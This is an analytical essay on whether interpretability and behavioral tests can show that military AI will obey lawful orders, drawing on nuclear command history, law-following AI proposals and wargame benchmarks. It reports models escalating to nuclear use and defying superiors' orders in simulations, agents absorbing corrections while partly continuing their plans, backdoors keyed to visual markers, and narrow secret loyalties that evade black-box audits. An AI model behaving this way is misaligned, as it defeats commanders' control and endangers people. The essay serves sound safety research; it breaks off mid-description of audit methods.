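# Interpretability as evidence that military AI will obey lawful orders in untested situations

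## Trusting a force that has never fought

Armed forces are beginning to give military tasks to AI systems that read orders, make plans and direct drones or other weapons with little human help. A state that relies on such a system needs grounds to believe that it will carry out lawful orders in a war and will not act without them. Most of the evidence so far comes from behavioral testing, in which evaluators put a model into chosen situations and judge it by what it does. Interpretability research, which reads or alters a model's internal computation to explain or predict its behavior, might add another kind of evidence. It is appealing for military use because the situations that matter most in a war often cannot be staged in peacetime.

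Suppose a navy has put one AI model in charge of a dozen armed, uncrewed boats that guard a strait. On the third day of the boats' first war, jamming cuts the link to headquarters. Hours later, one short message gets through with valid codes. It orders the boats to fire on a column of ships under the flag of a country that was neutral when the link went down. The model faced nothing like this in two years of exercises. The country may have since entered the war and the ships may be carrying an invasion force, or the enemy may have stolen the codes. The model has no way to check with headquarters. The admiral who deployed the boats wants them to fire in the first case and hold fire in the second, and had to decide months earlier whether to trust them to do so.

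### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners met a version of the admiral's problem some seventy years ago. A state with nuclear weapons wants them to work every time its leader properly orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or on an unauthorized order. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, credit the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the always/never dilemma. It is a dilemma because measures that strengthen one side tend to weaken the other. A lock that stops a thief from firing a missile can also stop the missile's own crew if the unlock code never arrives. The journalist Eric Schlosser made this conflict the center of *Command and Control* (2013), a history of American nuclear accidents. In a passage that The American Prospect quotes, he points out that a mechanism that makes a bomb less likely to explode in an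 accident can also make it more likely to be a dud in wartime.

The designers of the W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, were fully confident that it would work, but a large fraction of the warheads would have been duds. A moratorium on nuclear tests began in 1958, before the designers, who worked at the Livermore laboratory, had found a way to rule out a nuclear explosion if the warhead's conventional explosive went off by accident. So they added a mechanical safing device, which corroded. According to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), the device failed to complete its arming operation in a large number of the warheads that the laboratory sampled, and the number of duds was rising as the warheads aged.

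This fault showed up in samples from the stockpile, so nobody had to explode a warhead to discover it. To fix it, the laboratory replaced the whole primary, the fission stage that sets off the rest of the weapon, and needed a nuclear test to certify the new design. Inspection revealed the fault but could not establish that the replacement worked, and the same limit may apply to inspecting a neural network.

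Rules of procedure involve the same trade-off. In the 1990s a classified Pentagon investigation found that hackers could seize the main radio transmitter that sends launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer, reports in *Mad Fiction* that the Navy then rewrote its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. The new rule did not extend to the Air Force's Minuteman crews. Their missiles sit in silos on land, and in a surprise attack a crew that waits for confirmation may lose its missiles before confirmation arrives. A submarine is much harder to find, so its crew can wait with less risk.

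Both sides of the dilemma carry over to AI forces. A model might refuse a valid order, delay carrying it out, or keep fighting after headquarters has told it to stop. It might also open fire on a forged order or with no order at all. The remedies conflict, as they did with warheads. If engineers train the model in the strait to be suspicious of surprising orders, the boats will hold fire when an order comes with stolen codes, but quite possibly also when the order is genuine. Training it to act on any message with valid codes would let anyone who steals the codes command the boats.

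But some of the nuclear safeguards have no obvious place in such a unit. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to use a weapon, which is legal, from the ability to use it, which is physical. Nuclear states separate the two and also divide the ability, usually by a two-person rule, under which at least two people must agree before a step such as turning the launch keys. In the strait, headquarters keeps the authority, but the model has the entire ability to fire. The navy could install a second copy of the model and require both to agree, but identical copies given the same message will tend to make the same mistake. Weapons engineers call this a common-mode problem, and it can affect even different designs. Miller and colleagues describe a case from the 1960s in which seven different warhead designs turned out to share an unexpected sensitivity to radioactive aging.

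The closest nuclear precedent is pre-delegation, in which a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under set conditions, in case nobody can reach the president. Up to seven senior American commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers argue that a lock cannot prevent misuse of this authority, because an officer who is supposed to act after all communication has failed must already hold everything needed to issue a launch order. That officer must therefore be able to make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain. Pre-delegation makes it more certain that the weapons can be used when they are needed, but it weakens both the protection against unauthorized use and civilian control, which Feaver and Geers treat as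 a separate requirement. They consider the risk tolerable provided that the commanders operate with "complete integrity". An AI unit that has lost contact with headquarters is in much the same position, and whatever takes the place of integrity would have to be a property of the model.

### Why armed forces trust people

The officers who held pre-delegated authority had never fought a nuclear war. Feaver and Geers remark that, apart from the two bombs dropped on Japan, the US military has always prepared for nuclear war and never fought one. So the lack of a combat record does not by itself rule out trust. Governments had other grounds for trusting these officers, but those grounds are weak for a new model.

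One of them is training. Missile crews rehearse a large nuclear war in mock launch centers, and armies drill soldiers until they respond correctly without much thought. This works to the extent that habits from the exercise survive into the real event, and armies have centuries of experience with how far they do. Even so, young launch officers, in Blair's account, find that their training has only a thin connection to the real world. There is no comparable body of experience with models, and their training material may itself be artificial. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) discusses algorithms that would detect missile launches. Since no large collection of real nuclear attacks exists, developers would have to train them on simulated data, which makes a hidden flaw more likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025),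 Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, argues that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. A war in the strait would be smaller, but a simulation of it would still contain only what its builders thought to include.

Trust in untested subordinates probably depends more on shared background than soldiers usually acknowledge. When Eisenhower pre-delegated nuclear authority, he told his defense secretary to have the commanders briefed so that all would be "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit" of the instructions. That was a sensible request among people who had lived through the same wars, feared roughly the same things, and could guess fairly well what the others meant by "spirit" without a definition. A superior who wonders what a subordinate would do in an unforeseen case can start by asking "what would I do?" and usually get close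 to the right answer.

Commanders' trust also covers cases in which a good soldier departs from procedure. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz notes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. Lewis and Tertrais mention a submarine captain who indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order came in peacetime. They avoid relying too heavily on this example, since military discipline means that crews would follow the order in the vast majority of cases. Still, commanders count on their subordinates to have some common sense, mostly without having measured it.

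It is hard to say how much of this extends to a model. Today's models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can discuss the spirit of an order fluently, perhaps better than many officers, which is some reason for trust. But a superior's guess about a subordinate relies on both being human, and a model is not. A model that explains well when to question an order may still fail to question one in the strait, or may question far too many.

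A combat record is the most direct evidence of whether a force can be trusted. A battalion that held its ground last year will probably hold it again, and its commander knows which officers panicked. A new model has no such record, and building one is harder than for a battalion because developers often retrain and replace models. The version used in the next campaign may differ in unnoticed ways from the one that performed well in the last. Performance on routine missions is also weak evidence of how a model will respond to a rare order that arrives when the unit is cut off. Horowitz describes how users tend to overrate a technology early in its life and stop looking for errors. Later, they may distrust a system that has become reliable. Calibration, where trust matches performance, comes with knowledge and experience, and here that experience must come from war.

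Armed forces are not waiting for interpretability evidence before they adopt AI. By late 2026, the US military was using AI to analyze imagery and help with staff work. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts as the military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of November 30 that sets October 1, 2027 as the target for initial operation (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), though Congress must authorize a new command of this kind. The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers, but the mission does not specify how much those weapons will decide for themselves.

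Nuclear weapons are the exception, at least on paper. American nuclear command keeps the always/never rule under the names positive and negative control. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command promising Congress a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The same commander plans to use AI to speed up the human decisions. Such a promise is feasible where the weapons are few and communications are built to survive. It is much harder to keep for thousands of drones under jamming, because the enemy will attack their links to humans.

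### What there is to inspect inside a model

A model has one advantage over a soldier when a state is deciding whether to trust it. States screen the people who handle nuclear weapons but cannot read their minds, whereas an engineer with access to a model can record every number in it. The engineer must still work out what the numbers mean, which is difficult.

The model in the strait is a neural network, which is a very long calculation. When it receives its order, it turns the message and the sensor readings into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result into words or commands. The *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the calculation runs. Training sets them, and in an ordinary deployment they stay the same whatever message comes in. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular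 message, so a different order would produce different activations from the same weights.

A single activation rarely means much on its own, so researchers look for *features*, patterns across many activations that correlate with something a person could name, such as "this order may be forged".

If they already know which property they are looking for, they can train a *probe*, a small classifier that detects it from the model's activations. They would show the model thousands of orders they know to be genuine or forged, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They would then run the probe on the model's activations for the message in the strait to estimate whether the model represents the message as forged, regardless of what it reports to headquarters.

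A *sparse autoencoder* is useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. It is a second network that breaks the activations into many separate features, which people or other models then try to label. One feature might respond to forged orders and another to neutral flags, and many may not fit any label.

Probes and sparse autoencoders only read a model's activations, and a probe could detect a pattern that the model never uses. In *steering*, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and observe the effect on its behavior. If they add the "forged" direction while the model processes a genuine order, and the boats hold fire, that is evidence that the direction influences the decision.

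Researchers can do all of this in port, before the war, much like pulling W47 warheads from the stockpile to check whether their safing devices still moved. But Livermore's engineers knew what a working safing device should do because they had designed it, whereas nobody designed the part of the model that determines whether it obeys an order, and there may be no single part that does. Even when researchers have found, labeled and steered a pattern inside the model, they have observed it only in port. The admiral needs to know what the model will do in the strait, a situation nobody could stage, and it is an open question whether its internals can show that in advance.

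## Obedience, loyalty and lawfulness are different properties

The admiral's worry about the boats involves several questions: whether the model will carry out valid orders, whether it serves anyone besides its own commanders, and whether it will obey the law when following an order would break it. Evidence that answers one may have no bearing on the others, so it helps to define the properties before looking for them inside a model.

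A model is *obedient* if it carries out orders, including orders to stop, from whoever holds valid authority over it. It is *loyal* if it has no objective that favors another party over the legitimate chain of command. It is *lawful* if it acts within the law, which includes refusing clearly unlawful orders. Disobeying a lawful order is a crime for a human soldier, so lawfulness would ordinarily include obedience. To keep the two separate, "the law" here means only the rules that limit what a force may do, such as the law of war, not the soldier's duty to obey.

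A model can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose a model carries out every valid order, but also leaks the patrol schedule to a foreign navy and would shell a hospital if headquarters told it to. That model is obedient, but neither loyal nor lawful. A model whose only objective is its own side's victory might ignore a ceasefire order and shell the same hospital because enemy sailors are recovering there, which would make it loyal, but neither obedient nor lawful. A model that a contractor secretly trained to favor one company's tankers could be lawful without being obedient or loyal, if it never breaks the law of war but finds excuses to ignore orders that would take its boats away from those tankers.

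### An unwise order and an unlawful one

Headquarters orders the boats to leave the strait and escort a supply ship. The order is lawful, but the model forecasts that the enemy will slip through while they are gone. An obedient model may report its forecast, but it follows the order. Loyalty does not guarantee this, because a model that aims only at its own side's victory has a reason to stay. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, a proposed framework for governing military AI agents, calls this failure to obey belief resistance. The agent's picture of the situation, built from accumulated evidence, outweighs the operator's authority, and the operator cannot evaluate the agent's reasoning in real time. Sahoo would require the agent to defer to explicit overrides unless they violate hard-coded safety constraints. A commander who wants obedience has to accept that operators will sometimes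 overrule a model that is right.

A model that obeyed every validly coded message would, if ordered, fire on sailors in the water after their ship had sunk. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual uses firing on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order, and American service members must refuse such orders.

Under the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, disobeying an order is a crime only if the order is lawful. The Manual for Courts-Martial says that a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one risks being wrong about its lawfulness. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who obeyed an unlawful order can plead superior orders as a defense, but the defense fails if the soldier knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

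Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, acting on orders excuses a crime only if the person had a legal obligation to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, which leaves the defense mainly for war crimes. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its military law draws the line in much the same place. Some orders fall between those a soldier must obey and those a soldier must refuse. In these doubtful cases, the law leans toward obedience and often forgives an honest mistake.

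These rules work largely through the threat of punishment, and nobody can court-martial a model. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and requiring developers to design agents that refuse illegal actions even when their principals (the people they act for) order them. The paper warns of "AI henchmen", agents that serve their principals faithfully and break the law whenever that benefits the principal. A henchman can still look very law-abiding. The paper compares it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws because the time saved by speeding isn't worth the risk of getting caught with the drugs.

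Behavioral testing may fail to distinguish a henchman from a law-following model, because the two act alike whenever a violation would probably come to light. In a peacetime exercise, with evaluators watching, it nearly always would. The difference would show where a violation is less likely to be discovered, such as in a strait where communications are jammed.

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to achieve a minimum score on a law-following evaluation before they are deployed in high-stakes government work. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, stress that an agent must obey the law even when instructed to break it. The proposal gives priority to foundational laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law, and does not demand perfect compliance with every law. It also defines "loyal" more broadly than the definition above, as consistently acting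 for a principal's benefit according to instructions, which mixes loyalty with obedience.

### Two people who both claim command

Suppose the government at home splits. The president dismisses the defense minister, the minister calls the dismissal unconstitutional, and each sends the boats an order with working codes. An obedient model follows whoever holds valid authority, but the two dispute who that is. If anything settles the dispute, it is the law. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by Kokotajlo and colleagues, that developers could have trained military AI to respond to a genuinely ambiguous constitutional crisis by obeying its best interpretation of the law, or by staying out and leaving the crisis to human troops. Staying out is probably the safer default against a coup, but it would leave the strait open to the enemy.

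A model with a *secret loyalty* has a hidden objective that favors a particular person, group or state, so it would not need to work out who is in the right. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats secret loyalties as one of the main ways AI could help a small group seize power. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems take over their work, that check on power will remain only if somebody designs the systems to refuse too.

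Davidson and colleagues also worry about AI that is *openly* loyal to the head of an institution. Such a model can satisfy the definition of loyalty given here, as long as the head of the institution is the legitimate commander. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story set in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a military team of AI cyber agents to kill her opponent, and they hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. The agents needed no hidden objective to follow the commander in chief's order, so an audit for secret loyalties could have found nothing wrong with them beforehand. A human soldier would have had a duty to refuse the order, and lawful agents would have refused it.

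The split government also separates loyalty to an office from loyalty to a person. The two produce the same behavior while that person holds the office, but different behavior once the person loses it and keeps giving orders.

Tampering with a model can take simpler forms than a secret loyalty, which Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, place at the sophisticated end of a range of attacks. Systematic political bias is at the simple end, and ordinary evaluations should reveal it fairly easily. A basic backdoor is a trained response to a trigger. In one of their examples, an autonomous weapon avoids engaging any target that displays a certain visual marker. An enemy who had planted that backdoor in the boats could protect its ships by painting the marker on them. A model with a full secret loyalty works toward the attacker's goals in any situation, without needing a specific trigger.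 Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf but might in the near future.

A *narrow* secret loyalty, which favors one principal only under particular conditions, falls between these. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to have one, and black-box audits mostly missed it.

### An order to stop

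Obedience includes following an order from headquarters to stand down in the middle of an attack, just as it includes following an order to fire. Refusal to stand down may be harder to spot, because a model can accept the order and change very little. Sahoo calls this correction absorption. An agent that is good at replanning can fit a correction into its existing plan and carry on much as before.

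In Sahoo's invented example, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. The commander tells the drones to disregard it. One drone has collected more of the false evidence than the others. It acknowledges the instruction but shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the target. Sahoo would score compliance by dividing the change in behavior a correction produces by the change the commander intended. Full compliance scores 1, and this drone scores 0.4. To be certified, a system would need at least 0.9 on large corrections and 0.6 on moderate ones.

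The drone in the example disobeys, but it serves no other party and breaks no law, so an audit for disloyalty would test for the wrong thing. A good score in an exercise is also weak evidence of how the model will behave in the strait, where the correction may arrive only once, and late, after the model has spent hours accumulating evidence for its own assessment. Stolen codes are a danger here too, because someone could use them to forge a stand-down order and easily disarm the boats.

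### An order that depends on a disputed fact

The order for the boats to fire on the column of ships may well be lawful if the ships carry an invasion force, but not if they are neutral merchant ships, and the model cannot check which they are. Even a model whose dispositions were all obedient, loyal and lawful could sink the wrong ships, because it could have those dispositions without knowing who was on board.

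Cases like this support an old objection that law is too unsettled and too dependent on judgment for anyone to build it into a machine. Earlier legal scholars often assumed that a programmer would have to translate each rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that this is unnecessary because language models can already read and reason about law as lawyers write it, with some reliability. They add that legal systems, unlike ethics, have established ways of resolving disputes about what a rule means. Where the law is unclear, a model might act on a prediction of how a court would rule. That prediction would have to exclude improper influences, such as the chance of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence.

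Predicting how a court would rule helps less in war than elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court, and the same is surely true of many targeting decisions. They also leave open whether a model that rejects the president's reading of the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret it for the executive branch. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the proposal, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarize their ideas without trying to record a consensus. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers whether aligning a model to law is technically feasible.

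Military law seems to offer a better reply, but only to the part of the objection that concerns law. Soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders, but they do not have to resolve every hard question before they act. A model could work to the same standard even if the law stayed unsettled at the edges. The uncertainty in the strait, however, is mostly about facts, and some of the rules that apply to those facts require weighing values. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, note that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets and for proportionality, which means weighing an attack's expected military advantage against the harm it will do to civilians. Developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into military systems, and Assaad and Dorsey think doing so is arguably not technically possible. If they are right, a law-following model could reliably refuse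 to fire on shipwrecked sailors and still be a poor judge of the column.

### What to look for inside a model

O'Keefe and colleagues treat an intention, at least in large part, as a plan or disposition to act in ways that further some end. Researchers can look for such a plan or disposition in a model without deciding whether the model has experiences. Similarly, "the model knows" can mean that the model's activations carry the information and that the information affects what the model does.

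Evidence of obedience would show that the model's representation of an order as valid causally affects its choice of action. Researchers could test for this by steering that representation and checking whether the action changes, including for orders that the model rates as unwise. After a stand-down order, they would check whether the model's internal plan had changed, because a model can acknowledge the order without abandoning its plan.

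Loyalty is harder to support because it is the absence of something. If researchers find a representation of some outside party's interests, and altering it changes which ships the boats attack, they have strong evidence of disloyalty. If they find nothing, that is evidence of loyalty only to the extent that the search was thorough. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's hope that the field will eventually be able to verify that a model contains no features that would cause it to deliberately do some forbidden thing. A commander would want that kind of statement about loyalty, but it covers the whole model, so recording activations in port may not be enough to support it. A backdoor is always present in the weights, but its characteristic activations may appear only when the trigger does.

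Evidence of lawfulness would have to show that the model represents the legally relevant facts, such as that the people in the water are shipwrecked, and that this representation causes it to refuse. This alone would not rule out a henchman, which may refuse because it predicts that somebody will find out. In principle, researchers could suppress the model's representation of getting caught and see whether it still refuses. If it doesn't, it was probably refusing to avoid getting caught. Researchers have made some progress in understanding what happens inside a model when it refuses a request, but recognizing an unlawful order may involve different internal processes.

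### Concealed and sincere failure

Any of these properties can appear to fail in two quite different ways. In a *concealed* failure, the model represents correctly what the order or the law requires, acts against it, and hides the fact. In a *sincere* failure, it misreads the order, the law or the situation, and then acts on the misreading in good faith. (A model that openly refuses an order has not concealed anything, and its commander at least knows where things stand.)

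Let *r* be what the situation requires of the boats, *b* what the model internally represents as required, and *s* what it reports as required. A lie detector for models, such as a probe trained on the activations behind honest and dishonest statements, in effect tests whether *s* differs from *b*. Suppose the model correctly identifies the ships as an invasion force that it should stop, but holds fire out of a secret loyalty and tells headquarters that they are neutral merchant ships. Then *b* equals *r* and *s* differs from both, so a good detector can detect the lie. If the model sincerely takes the invasion force for merchant ships, *s* equals *b* and both differ from *r*. A perfect lie detector would then correctly classify the model as honest, because it reports what it believes.

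Catching a sincere failure requires comparing *b* with *r*, and *r* is not inside the model. Interpretability may still help with *b*. In port, engineers can stage cases where they know the right answer, read the model's interpretation, and correct it where it is wrong. But somebody has to supply the right answer, and in the strait nobody who knows it can reach the boats.

An adversary can exploit this. Sahoo describes how planted intelligence or spoofed sensors could shift an agent's reading of an order to suit the enemy: "The command is authentic; the interpretation is manipulated". The agent can be manipulated this way without concealing anything. Even deliberate sabotage can work without making the model lie. If the backdoor that Banerjee and Aarne describe works by making the boats misclassify any ship with the painted marker as harmless, the model's report that the ship is harmless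 matches its own representation, even though the person who planted the backdoor is a traitor.

In legal judgment, the two kinds of failure can look identical from outside. O'Keefe and colleagues want a way to tell whether an agent is trying in good faith to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law or just rationalizing. A lie detector might help there, if the model represents its stated legal argument as a pretext. But the admiral could not use it to check whether a good-faith interpretation was correct, because a model that had honestly misread the law of neutrality would pass the lie detector and still fire on the column.

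## What behavioral tests can and cannot show

An exercise can reveal whether the model in the strait has misread the law of neutrality, which a lie detector cannot do. The navy decides in advance whether the ships in the exercise are neutral, so it can compare what the boats do with the right answer. Behavioral testing can therefore catch sincere failures as well as concealed ones without anyone understanding the model's internals, but only if the failures occur during the test.

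### Models in simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of the same language model each govern an imaginary country for 14 turns. Each turn, a copy could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each of five models in each of three starting scenarios. No model significantly reduced tensions over the course of the games, even in a scenario that began without conflict. In some games the escalation score jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. Nuclear actions were rare. In the scenario without an initial conflict, they made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training took them about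 7 percent of the time.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games in which they played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model announced an intention and privately chose an action that did not have to match it. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and Claude in 86 percent. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Only Gemini chose full strategic nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more severe one.

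These figures depend heavily on how the researchers set up the game. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of Payne's games without a deadline and in every game with one. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border dispute between two nuclear powers in which AI players found ways to avoid war as long as they set their own agendas, even after one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players started using nuclear weapons.

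League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives in the game rather than the models' dispositions. They don't claim to have shown this, because they ran each version only a few times and their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Rivera and colleagues suspected the training material, because scholars of international relations write much more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate. Knowing which explanation is right would help the admiral, since a navy can rewrite a model's instructions far more easily than it can retrain the model.

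A model that plays a head of state has nobody to obey, so these games are weak evidence about obedience. A model that uses nuclear weapons when it plays the president might still hold fire when a president orders it to. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed!*, came closer to the admiral's question. In 14,400 simulations with 12 models, they found that models could take catastrophic actions and deceive others without anyone inducing them to, and that stronger reasoning often made this more likely. Some models also violated commands from their superiors. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), summarizing the study in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that these violations included nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

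*Introducing NDM Bench* (Scale AI, 2026) presented the newest benchmark in this area on December 3. Scale AI, which evaluates AI models, built it with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, in which a model advises a real state and picks one of a few fixed options. The researchers gave eight models every version of every scenario five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these responses were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

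The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of escalation prompts. For 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often. Models picked a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines. It is harder to find a strategic reason why some models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

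Jensen and colleagues don't specify correct answers, partly because experts disagree so much about nuclear policy, so their benchmark can show that a model is inconsistent but not that it is wrong. Tests of obedience are easier to grade, at least when the order is clear and clearly lawful, because the grader only has to check whether, for example, a boat stood down when ordered to.

### How much a clean record proves

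Behavioral tests can easily miss rare disobedience. Suppose a model would launch a strike against orders in 0.3 percent of runs. Evaluators would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no disobedience in 100 runs and a 5 percent chance in 1,000 runs.

Let *p* be a model's true failure rate and *n* the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Evaluators who see no failures in *n* trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. To lower that bound to one in a million, they need about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

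A clean test record is also weaker evidence of future obedience than it seems. Suppose the evaluators initially treat every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *n* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is barely more than half when *n* is large. A navy that has tested a thousand orders without a failure, and expects to give a thousand more in a war, would have roughly even odds of seeing at least one failure.

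Engineers of aircraft and other safety-critical systems have known about this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that standard statistical methods would require exorbitant amounts of testing for software on which lives depend. Reliability growth models, which predict future reliability from past failures and repairs, did not solve the problem, and neither did fault-tolerant designs, which run several separately written programs and assume that they fail independently. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers usually don't rigorously demonstrate that they have met them. Littlewood's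 *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

The number of trials is less of an obstacle with language models. Jensen and colleagues collected about 375,000 responses for one paper, and a navy could collect many more. Making the trials representative is harder, because evaluators would have to draw them from the same mix of situations that the boats will meet in the war, and nobody knows that mix beforehand.

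Suppose that 99 percent of wartime orders resemble those in the exercises and 1 percent don't. Three million clean trials would bound the failure rate on familiar orders at about one in a million, but they would put no bound on the failure rate on unfamiliar ones, so the overall rate could still be as high as 1 percent. If the enemy works out which situations confuse the boats, it will create more of them.

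One of Payne's games shows how a good record can mislead. GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns when its opponent, Gemini, had to predict its move on the last turn before the deadline. Gemini cited the pattern of restraint and predicted an all-out conventional mobilization. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had plenty of evidence about GPT-5.2's behavior, but none from a last turn.

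The 3/*n* rule also assumes that trials are independent, and test questions usually aren't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, but its answers can't be counted as thousands of independent trials, because all the escalation prompts are variations on 76 scenarios. Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario as the unit of analysis because answers within a scenario are correlated. With 76 trials, the rule gives an upper bound of about 4 percent on the share of scenarios in which the model would choose nuclear use. That bound also assumes the scenarios are a random sample of crises, but two experts wrote them. Military officers reviewed some of the scenarios and judged all of those valid, which is evidence that the scenarios are plausible but doesn't show that they are representative.

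The boats' errors in the strait would not be independent either, and the consequences depend on how closely those errors are correlated. Suppose each of the twelve boats has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly firing on the column. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fires is about 12 in 1,000, and one may be enough to start a war with a neutral country. If the boats run identical copies that always make the same choice, the chance is only one in 1,000, but all twelve would fire. Real copies would probably fall between these cases, given how often models in the benchmark answered the same prompt differently.

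Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, argues for basing trust on tests. Callahan, who works at Scale AI, would replace the broad question of whether AI can be trustworthy with the question of whether the military can prove that a specific system does a specific task lawfully. In one example, a surveillance system watches a convoy of pickup trucks, the kind both civilians and irregular fighters drive. Testers would try the system on thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes, red teams would try to fool it, and testers would retest it as new data came in from the field.

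This seems right for recognizing trucks. The task comes up constantly, most images have a correct answer, and if the system made no errors on 3,000 representative scenes, its error rate would probably be below one in 1,000. That may well be good enough where a person checks the result. But the boats may receive an order like the one in the strait only once, and field data about that order would arrive after they had acted.

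### A loyalty that tests do not trigger

A secret loyalty makes the problem of representative trials worse, because somebody may have designed it to stay inactive in ordinary situations. Lamerton and Roger studied a narrow loyalty to a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if the user acted on them, the model encouraged the user to act. This happened in about 70 percent of such conversations at all three model sizes tested (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights). The loyalty appeared in at most one conversation in 40 when the user did not express such views, and in at most one in 100 when the views favored a different politician.

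They then audited the models with five static black-box methods, which use a fixed list of prompts. For example, they asked a model directly about its loyalties, wrote the beginning of its answer, or let it write both the user's side of the conversation and its own. They collected 30 responses from each model with each method.

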